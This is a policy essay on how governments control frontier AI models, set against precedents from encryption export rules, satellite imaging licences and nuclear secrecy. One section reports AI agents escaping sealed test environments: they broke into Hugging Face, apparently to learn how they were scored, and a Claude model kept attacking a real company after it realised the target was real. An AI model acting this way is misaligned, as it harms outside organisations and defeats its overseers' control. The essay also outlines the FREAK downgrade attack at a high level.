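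On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the government also barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

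In April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation while a separate case went ahead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But on 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after it had taken two of the three measures Anthropic challenged. By the time of the ruling, the government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

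Lin's ruling makes it more reasonable to suspect that the June order was retaliation too. It does not show that it was, because it concerned the February and March measures. Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the order and writing that it proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government also reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber abilities.

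Sacks denied that the order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute, according to a blog post by Reece (2026). Reece suspected that the mistrust had influenced both sides anyway. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon and that it reflected the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, Kessler pointed to CAISI.

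Some facts support the government. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested heavily in Anthropic and had little obvious reason to invent a problem. The order also came from a different department, which lifted it after 18 days. Officials looking for an excuse to hurt Anthropic could have objected to the launch beforehand, but apparently they did not. A hasty reaction to an alarming report seems at least as likely as revenge, although officials who already distrusted the company may have been quicker to believe the worst.

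The four House members asked Commerce whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and requested the results. If GPT-5.5 did as badly as Fable 5, the decision to send an order only to Anthropic would be hard to explain on security grounds. If Fable 5 gave away much more than GPT-5.5, Sacks's account would be considerably more credible.

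## Risks and discoveries that come before any launch

Two security problems in 2026 arose without a model launch. Models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and AI companies privately told the US government about weaknesses in encryption that people already use. Staged access, government review and the June order against Anthropic all control who outside a company can use its models, and are based on the assumption that the danger begins when outsiders get access. Even the government's 30 days under Executive Order 14409 are counted back from the day that trusted partners get a model.

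### Models that broke out of tests

In July OpenAI's agents got out of a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open models and datasets. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to work out how the test was scoring them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible.

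Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into the real systems of an outside organisation, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Three organisations were affected. The models had instructions to break into simulated networks and had been told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the test environment.

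In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's real data. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful code on the public internet, where it ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and then got further into a security company's network. An internal research model broke into a third company's application. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything.

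The research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 carried on after reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic saw this as a tentative sign that newer models behave better, but three uncontrolled cases are too few to show whether they do.

Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company would expect about 43 break-ins in a million runs. This estimate is very rough because four of the six runs came from the same faulty test, and fixing that test would have prevented most of the break-ins.

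Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what these models did, so the models were more dangerous in testing than they would have been as products. A rule that requires more testing before launch could add to this risk unless the testers secure their own systems. This includes government testers, since CAISI often tests models with reduced safeguards.

Both companies slowed their work. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records, and later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

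In September OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got past network restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving the release could not make OpenAI's own tests of the model safer.

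### Theft and internal use

Rules on model launches bind the developer, but someone who steals a model's weights can run them without any safeguards. Anthropic has admitted that a determined state might succeed in stealing model weights.

A longer review can make a theft more harmful. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model 90 days before its planned launch, and officials then delay the launch by 60 days. The service would then have the model for 150 days before most defenders can use it. Officials may still have good reasons to ask for the delay, but the weights need to be secure before the review starts.

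Weights are at least hard to move unnoticed. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte at one byte each. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold it to 1 megabit per second, copying the file takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds,

or about 93 days. A one-megabyte paper on how to break a widely used code would take eight seconds.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raised the possibility of spies stealing such discoveries from AI companies. It quoted Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, who said the companies should secure their models "like the national security assets they've become". Companies also lose information by accident. In March 2026 security researchers found nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files that anyone could open, including a draft announcement of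 Claude Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. This was much less serious than losing the model's weights would be, but it suggests that even a company that worries about secrecy makes simple mistakes.

A company can also keep a powerful model for its own use. If its staff use the model to search the software that runs power stations, they may soon find flaws that no government knows about. The company's own government would want to fix them, its intelligence agencies might want to use them abroad, and foreign spies would have a reason to break into the company. Digital Watch asked whether informal contact with governments is enough oversight when a few private companies hold such a model. A rule that applies only to launches would not require the company to tell anyone. The EU's duty to notify comes closer to covering this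 case, because it depends on how much computing a developer uses for training.

### Anthropic's published work on encryption

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. The most common systems are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. No such computer exists yet, but NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards in the United States, has published replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

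In July Anthropic published an attack by Mythos Preview on HAWK, a candidate for a future signature standard. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack. Anthropic announced the result on NIST's public forum the same day. It explained that there was little reason to wait because nobody had deployed HAWK.

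The company's next result concerned the lattice standards themselves. On 16 November it shared its findings with several outside cryptographers, and it published them two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a new group of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, describes a quantum attack whose cost grows unusually slowly. In simplified form,

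cost ≈ n^(c × log₂ n) = 2^(c × (log₂ n)²),

where n is the size of each structured part of the lattice and c is a constant. With n = 256 the cost is 2^(64c), and with n = 512 it is 2^(81c). So doubling n raises the exponent by only about 27%, where cryptographers had expected it to roughly double.

This does not help anyone attack the standards in use, because c is so large. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break their smallest versions, and no conceivable computer could perform that many. The known attacks, which are also impractical, need far fewer operations. CIRG recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, since a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves far more easily.

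The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed the result had no practical consequences for current systems, but said it had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. That caution was reasonable because attacks often improve after publication. The same research increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

### The warning of 2 December

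Two days after Anthropic's publication, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They said the advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

The NSA separately told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it told them to find and remove several methods that the government does not approve for those networks, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. The agency did not say that anyone had broken these methods, and it left the lattice standards unchanged. It also did not name the companies or the algorithms at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

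The rest comes from press reports and inference. An unnamed US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story. This is plausible because the published attack is on the new standards, which the NSA was telling people to adopt faster.

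*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the main theories about the secret findings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone might have found a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use that word more loosely than other people. They may call a system broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if it would still take centuries. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

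On 3 December, NIST (2026) published its own short statement. According to Soghoian, NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research, and promised an earlier date for retiring the older standards. The statement did not name an algorithm either, and it did not address the private disclosures.

A day later, *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) relayed reports in the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* that the NSA, before issuing the public warning, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Any further work would be done by a small team in close coordination with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied this. If the reports are right, the request went further than any launch rule, because it concerned what the companies' staff could do with their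 own models.

### Who decides when to publish

Coordinated disclosure is a well-established procedure for reporting software flaws. The finder tells the maintainer privately, the maintainer writes a patch, and the finder publishes the details later, often after about 90 days.

The procedure works badly for a weakness in the mathematics of encryption. No single maintainer can fix a weak elliptic curve, because thousands of companies have built it into browsers, payment systems and equipment that may stay in use for decades. President Trump's June order on encryption gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum key exchange, and until 2035 to finish the transition.

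Replacing the encryption also does nothing for messages that an attacker has already recorded. Cryptographers use a simple rule for this, known as Mosca's inequality. Data is at risk if

years to replace the encryption + years the data must stay secret > years until someone can break it.

If a hospital needs 4 years to replace its encryption and has to keep records private for 20, an attack that becomes practical in 15 years would still expose many of those records. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

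Publishing an attack could help attackers break encryption sooner, but it would also push organisations to replace theirs sooner. By issuing a warning without details on 2 December, the agencies tried to speed up the replacement without helping attackers. That is a good reason to withhold details, but organisations also need to know what to replace first. Soghoian worried that they would rush the change and take important systems down. If Valsorda guessed the algorithm correctly from the guidance, withholding its name did little to hide it from foreign intelligence services, which can read the guidance too.

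It is unclear who has the final say over whether such discoveries are published. The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose flaws that it has found. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Companies made these discoveries, so they could presumably publish them unless some other law prevented it. The NSA can ask them not to, but it has the same conflict of interest as with unpatched software flaws. Soghoian wants people from outside the intelligence agencies involved in such decisions, which seems sensible given that conflict. He also asked whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, but he had no evidence that it did.

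Anthropic itself chose when to publish its lattice paper, after showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the government. Rumours spread before publication, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi criticised the company for leaving people like him to reassure the public. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on commentators who did not wait for the paper. Anthropic could have prevented much of the alarm by announcing a date and saying the result did not threaten any system in use.

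CIRG asked AI companies to tell cryptographers which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted them and how much effort they had spent on each. Information about failed attacks would help organisations choose a replacement, and would help attackers much less than a working method would.

### Why launches still matter

A launch is still the largest change in who can use a model. Anthropic had about 200 partners for Mythos Preview in June, whereas anyone with an account could use Fable 5. Most employees and vetted partners don't want to attack a hospital, but among millions of customers a few probably do. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests were serious, but they affected only three organisations, and no person had chosen them as targets.

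A launch is also easy to observe. Officials can read the date on the company's website, and they can buy access and test the safeguards themselves. Internal use leaves no public trace. Anthropic and its testing partner didn't notice the break-ins that began in April until late July, and at least two of the victims learned of them only when Anthropic contacted them. To enforce a rule about testing or internal use, a government would need to place inspectors inside the company or require it to keep records and report incidents, and it would still depend on the company to notice when something went wrong.

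## Encryption and satellite images as precedents

The US government tried to keep commercial technology from foreign adversaries long before it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. Opponents of AI controls often point to encryption software, since the government dropped most restrictions on it in 2000. Commercial satellite images are a less familiar precedent, and the government still restricts some of them.

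A precedent carries over only if the features that caused its outcome are present in the new case. Encryption programs and AI models are both software, for example, but that settles little, because some software is quite easy to control. Four features seem more likely to matter:

- How cheaply can people copy it? If copying costs nothing, a control can fail as soon as one copy gets out.
- Can foreigners supply it? If they can, a control on American companies mostly moves sales abroad.
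- Can the state see how people use it? If it can, officials can act on signs of misuse and do not have to restrict everyone in advance.
- Does protection need wide access? If ordinary people need the thing to protect themselves, withholding it also does harm.

One precedent rarely shows which of its features decided the outcome, because several often favor the same outcome. A second precedent with different features helps, as does one whose features changed over time.

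### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption software as a weapon. It was on the US Munitions List, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. Americans could use whatever encryption they liked within the United States.

Officials judged products largely by the length of their keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and someone who doesn't have it can try every possible number until one works. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. From 1992 companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a quick review, but they usually needed an individual licence for anything stronger.

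In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed how weak even 56-bit keys were. For less than $250,000 it built a machine that tested about 90 billion keys a second, and found the right one in 56 hours. A machine of that speed would need these times to try every key:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
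| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, or about 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

Because of the limit, Netscape made two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke the encryption of the export version in eight days, using idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

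The controls were hard to enforce because software was easy to copy. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The rules did not cover printed books, so in 1997 volunteers took the source code of a newer version to Europe in book form and scanned it into computers.

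### The move to Commerce and the Bernstein case

In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. In a memorandum, Clinton (1996) explained that people outside the military increasingly used encryption to protect legitimate privacy, and that the encryption market mattered to the American economy.

In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, Clinton (1996) determined that exporting encryption products could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available. He ruled out public disclosure or court review of the facts about foreign availability because either might reveal classified information. He also gave the Justice Department a vote on export licences.

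In the order, Clinton also told officials not to treat encryption software as "technology", but to control it because of what it could do, regardless of any value it had as information. This avoided a question that came up again in 2026, when lawyers could not tell whether Commerce considered Claude to be "technology".

Courts were already considering that distinction. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program as a graduate student and wanted to publish its source code with a paper explaining it. Export rules required him to get a licence before putting the code on the internet, where foreigners could read it. Courts almost never review export licensing decisions, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) pointed out, so he had to claim that the rules violated a constitutional right.

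On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules operated as a "prepublication licensing scheme", which made them a prior restraint on speech. The majority treated source code as a language in which programmers exchange ideas, but Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) notes that it did not regard all software as expression. Judge Bright, who joined Fletcher in the majority, saw merit in the dissent's view that source code often expresses nothing, according to Internet Library.

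The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government then loosened the rules. Under the January 2000 rules, companies could export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review, and programmers could put source code online if they notified the government. In April 2000 the court sent the case back without deciding it, and Bernstein's later complaint that the new rules were still too burdensome failed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

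*Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent for AI than people often assume. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but source code is text that one programmer writes and others read. Nobody can read a trillion weights, so a developer who wanted to publish them would find it harder to show that they express ideas. A customer of a hosted model gets no code, so they would have to rely on a right to receive the model's answers.

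### What the encryption controls cost and achieved

One cost appeared long after the government had dropped the limits. Many websites and browsers still contained code for the weak export keys so that they could work with old software. In March 2015 researchers described an attack on this code, called FREAK:

1. An attacker on the network between a browser and a website changes the browser's first message so that it asks for export-grade encryption.
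2. A website that still supports this replies with a 512-bit key for RSA. That is weak, because RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table above.
3. A browser with a particular flaw accepts the key, although it never asked for a weak one.
4. The attacker breaks the key on rented computers, for about $100 and in less than a day, and can then read or alter the traffic.

About a third of encrypted websites were vulnerable to the attack at first, including the NSA's. Researchers found two related attacks, Logjam and DROWN, within about a year. It is not publicly known how often criminals or spies used any of the three attacks. But a rule meant to weaken foreigners' encryption had left a hole in software that Americans used too.

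This harm doesn't carry over directly to AI. A browser with weak keys exposed both its user and the website at the other end, but a model that refuses to write exploits for foreign customers doesn't weaken anyone else's security.

The security services had a serious case for the controls. The NSA's work depends on reading foreign communications, and the FBI feared that wiretaps would become useless. Both knew that a determined spy could get PGP, but most people use whatever encryption their software comes with, so limiting mass-market products could keep a lot of foreign traffic readable for years. On this view, Clinton could hold without contradiction that exports did harm even when foreign products were available.

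Outsiders can't check how much intelligence the controls preserved. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended relaxing them gradually rather than abolishing them. Most of the committee's members had received classified briefings, but it still concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing classified information. The controls were probably most worthwhile in the early 1990s, when few businesses needed encryption. Once people began to shop and bank online, weak keys put far more people at risk.

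All four features worked against these controls. Copying an encryption program cost nothing, foreigners could write their own, officials could not see who used them, and a conversation was safe only if both ends used strong encryption. So this case cannot show which feature mattered most.

### Licences for cameras in orbit

Satellite images are more useful for separating the features, because one feature changed a great deal while the others changed less. No private imaging satellites existed when Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act in 1992. The Act requires American operators to get a licence from the Commerce Department, which delegates licensing to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean agency.

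Licences used to limit how much detail a company could sell. For ordinary photographs the limit was half a metre until 2014, when the government relaxed it to a quarter of a metre. Radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night, had a similar limit. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) reported that American radar companies could not sell images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors offered 0.24. A parked aircraft that takes up 15 by 10 metres fills

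150 ÷ 0.5² = 600 cells

of the American image and about 2,600 cells of the foreign one. A customer who wanted to know what kind of aircraft it was would probably buy the foreign image.

Licences can also require a company to stop collecting or distributing images for a time. The regulations call this a limited-operations directive, though most people call it shutter control.

According to NOAA, these restrictions largely protected national security at first, because American companies were often the only source of the images. But since 2006, more than 250 foreign systems had become operational or were being planned, and more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites. The agency thought American rules had sometimes contributed to this by driving operators overseas. The administration behind the 2020 rule wanted companies to base themselves in the United States, so the rule's account of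 the restrictions' drawbacks may favor industry, but the growth in foreign satellites is hard to dispute.

In 2019 the government had proposed sorting satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The Pentagon worried especially about radar satellites that can track targets on the ground, and Breaking Defense (2020) reported that the draft would have banned sending radar data outside the United States. The final rule dropped the risk categories and sorted satellites by what customers could already buy elsewhere:

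| Tier | Who already sells substantially the same images | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | The basic conditions only, with no duty to obey shutter control |
| 2 | Only US-licensed companies | Shutter control, and limits on photographing other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus possible temporary conditions |

Two sets of images are "substantially the same" if a customer could use one in place of the other. The temporary conditions in Tier 3 give the government time to adapt its own operations, for example by hiding equipment that a new kind of camera can detect. These conditions last for one year, with up to two one-year extensions. After that, the Secretary of Defense or State has to ask personally for more time.

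Under the current regulations, published in eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), officials have seven days to assign a tier to a complete application and 60 days to decide on the licence. They must presume that the company will follow the rules unless they have specific, credible evidence that it won't. A satellite can move to a lower tier once foreign companies offer comparable images. Images of Israel are subject to a limit in every tier, but even that limit depends on the resolution already on sale.

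The rule is close to a legal version of marginal uplift, and the opposite of Clinton's position on encryption. NOAA reasoned that even strict regulation of the operator could not prevent the harm a Tier 1 satellite might do. The weakness of that reasoning is that "available" does not mean equally easy for everyone to get. A militia may depend on an American company's website for images that an army with money and a friendly supplier could quickly get abroad.

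### Requests during the war with Iran

The government has never formally used shutter control, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in detail.

In 2026 the US government asked satellite companies to withhold images. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, photographs most of the world's land once a day. In early March, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, it delayed new images of the region by four days, then by two weeks. In April it told customers that the government had asked every imaging company to withhold pictures of the conflict indefinitely, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet had restored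 its Middle East images. By late November companies were again withholding images at Washington's request, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026).

The worry was that Iran could use the pictures to target American troops. In May CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company, and Iran had other sources. NDTV's *Iran Bought Chinese Satellite In Orbit*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that leaked documents showed Iran's Revolutionary Guards had acquired a Chinese-built satellite already in orbit and used it to watch American bases. In September US officials said that Iran had also obtained detailed images from Chinese sources before a missile attack on 17 July that killed three American soldiers in Jordan, according to Ynetnews' *Iran obtained Chinese satellite images before deadly strike on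 US troops* (2026). Ynetnews also reported that China denied any involvement and that analysts thought the images were only part of what Iran knew.

This is roughly what one would expect from the 2020 rule. Iran could still see the bases without American images, though withholding them may have forced Iran to rely on fewer or slower sources.

Journalists and aid groups lost more. Commercial images had helped show that the United States had probably bombed an Iranian school, killing 175 people. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to stop an enemy from using the pictures for targeting. He guessed that officials wanted the indefinite hold because earlier images had embarrassed them. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, said the hold "probably will start a precedent" and also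 thought it affected what Americans could learn more than it affected the battlefield.

The form of the restriction matters for AI as well. If the government orders a satellite company to stop, it must limit the order to the smallest area and shortest period necessary. A request has no such limit. A request may also have been the government's only option with some companies, since a Tier 1 operator does not have to obey an order. Planet still complied with the request, and defence and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of its business. OpenAI faced a similar choice when the administration asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

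Restrictions can also increase foreign supply. Foreign governments became more interested in buying their own satellites after the United States cut Ukraine off from some images in 2025. In November experts warned that the new restrictions could fail to achieve their security aims while helping Chinese companies, according to Abdel-Ghani (2026) in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*.

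### When Congress made satellites munitions

While the government was loosening its encryption rules, Congress tightened the rules on exporting satellites. American companies had been launching communications satellites on Chinese rockets. After two of those launches failed, in 1995 and 1996, the satellite makers Loral and Hughes helped work out why. Many in Congress feared that the companies' advice would also improve Chinese missiles, which use much of the same technology. From March 1999, a company needed a State Department licence to export a commercial satellite or its parts, as it would for a weapon.

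American companies' share of the world satellite market then fell, by most industry counts from well over half to less than half within a decade. The industry blamed the controls, and European manufacturers used the controls in their marketing. One European manufacturer built satellites without controlled American parts, and China launched one of these satellites in 2007.

It is much harder to say how much of the fall the controls caused. Demand collapsed when the telecoms boom ended around 2001, and European companies were improving anyway. The market is also small enough for a few contracts to change the figures. In a year with 20 orders for large satellites, moving three from American to European companies lowers the American share by 15 percentage points. Judging the controls also means weighing the lost market share against how much they slowed China's missile programme, and there is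 no good public measure of that.

Congress partly reversed itself in 2013 but kept the ban on exports to China. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list the following year. The narrower rule makes sense if the main danger was helping China's missile program, since selling a satellite to Canada had never posed that danger.

### Hosted models and open weights

The four features give different answers for a hosted model and for open weights:

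| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| How cheaply can people copy it? | Copying requires theft or a large distillation effort | The download is nearly free, though running a large model is expensive |
| Can foreigners supply it? | Yes, but usually some months later | Yes, and Chinese companies publish many of the strongest |
| Can the state see its use? | The developer can, and officials can ask it for records | No, unless a hosting company keeps records |
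| Does protection need wide access? | Partly | Partly |

A hosted model is most like an imaging satellite in the years when few foreigners had one. Both kinds of company keep the equipment, sell only its output, and can refuse a customer. The AI company can also see more of what its customers do, since an imaging company knows who bought a picture of an air base but not how the buyer used it. The satellite precedent therefore suggests that controls on hosted models can work for a while.

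That time would be short, because the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by several months. A one-year condition copied from Tier 3 would often outlast the lead it was meant to protect. Assigning a tier would also be harder. Officials can compare two cameras partly by their resolution in metres, but an AI model may be ahead in one skill and not in another. Claude Mythos Preview seemed well ahead of older models at writing exploits but perhaps not at finding flaws, so NOAA's approach might have put it in Tier 3 for the first skill and Tier 1 for the second.

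Open weights are more like PGP. Once someone has downloaded them, an American export rule can stop Americans from helping to spread them, but it can't retrieve existing copies. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* describes how Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, used 16 Nvidia processors to train a model that finds aircraft and warships in its images. Controls on chips might have made that training harder, but they do not stop the company from copying the finished model for a customer abroad.

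The comparison with encryption is weakest in the last row of the table. Strong encryption makes a bank customer's messages safer as soon as she uses it, and gives a thief very little help in reading them. A model that finds software flaws protects a small hospital only after someone installs the patches, and it helps thieves in the meantime. The failure of the encryption controls is good evidence that a government would struggle to stop open weights from spreading, but much weaker evidence that their spread would do as little harm as the spread of encryption did.

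## Nuclear secrecy and pathogen research as precedents

Encryption spread quickly because software is free to copy. Nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly, even though physicists in many countries know how they work, so people who want tight control of AI often prefer the nuclear comparison. Pathogen research lies somewhere in between, because anyone can read a paper about a dangerous experiment, but the virus it produces is hard to handle without a laboratory.

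### Information that is secret from birth

In early 1946 American officials had two ideas about how to control the atomic bomb. The State Department published a plan for international control that relied on physical control of materials and explicitly not on secrecy, according to *liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the history blog Restricted Data. Congress added secrecy to its own bill that spring. The bill had originally included a section that called for releasing technical information "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but Congress replaced it with a section on controlling information before President Truman signed the bill in August.

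The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the material for bombs and the plants that made it. A five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army. The Act also created a category, Restricted Data, for all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, and on using that material for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe.

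A document normally becomes secret when an official decides it should be, but nuclear information that counts as Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists, even if the person who worked it out has never had a government job. If the same rule covered software flaws, a student who found one in a hospital's records system could break the law by telling the hospital. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces this automatic secrecy to the wartime Manhattan Project, where officials treated all atomic information as "born classified" and gave little thought to the principles of classification until they wanted to release some of it.

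Companies could do little with atomic energy under these rules. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let them own and run reactors under licence, and people with security clearances could see some of the secret information they needed. The Restricted Data category remained, and the government kept ownership of the nuclear fuel for another ten years. In 1957 Congress also capped what reactor companies would have to pay after an accident, because insurers would not cover a catastrophe in full. A commercial industry can therefore operate inside a security regime, but this industry began as a government monopoly that officials gradually opened. Frontier AI began in private companies, so officials would have to take control away from them to impose a similar regime.

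### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist and anti-nuclear activist, wrote an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued to stop publication, arguing that the article contained Restricted Data, no matter where he had got the information.

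In 1971, the Supreme Court had made such orders very hard to get when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction in March. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would harm free speech, while wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war.

The injunction lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of a government library at Los Alamos. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter that revealed much of the same design, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the government can stop people from publishing what they have worked out themselves, so the case is a weak precedent for either side in a dispute over AI.

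One difference between Morland's article and model weights favours the government. Morland's readers couldn't build a hydrogen bomb because they had no plutonium, but someone who downloads the weights of a model that writes exploits needs only enough computers to run it.

### Why material was easier to control than knowledge

With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years after Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb from published information, and they produced a credible design. Secrecy had slowed others down, but it could not keep the basic knowledge from capable physicists.

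Material was another matter. Only about 0.71% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that bombs use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, counts 25 kilograms of it in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. Even a plant that wasted nothing would have to process

25 kg ÷ 0.0071 ≈ 3,500 kg

of natural uranium for each bomb. The early plants were enormous and used as much electricity as a city. Inspectors can weigh the uranium that enters a declared plant, weigh what comes out, and ask about any difference.

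Inspection has also failed, as when Iraq hid much of its weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Newer enrichment plants, which use centrifuges, are much smaller and easier to hide than earlier types. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Treaties and alliances are part of the reason, since several rich countries could have built a bomb but chose not to.

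This history helps separate features that the encryption case could not. The same government tried to control both nuclear knowledge and nuclear material under the same law. The knowledge could be copied and spread, while every new bomb needed its own supply of material. This is fairly good evidence that ease of copying matters more than the severity of the law.

### Computer chips as the scarce material

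The usual candidate for AI's scarce material is computing hardware. The most advanced chips come from very few factories, and a large data centre is about as hard to hide as an early enrichment plant. Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A training run at the old American threshold of 10²⁶ operations then takes

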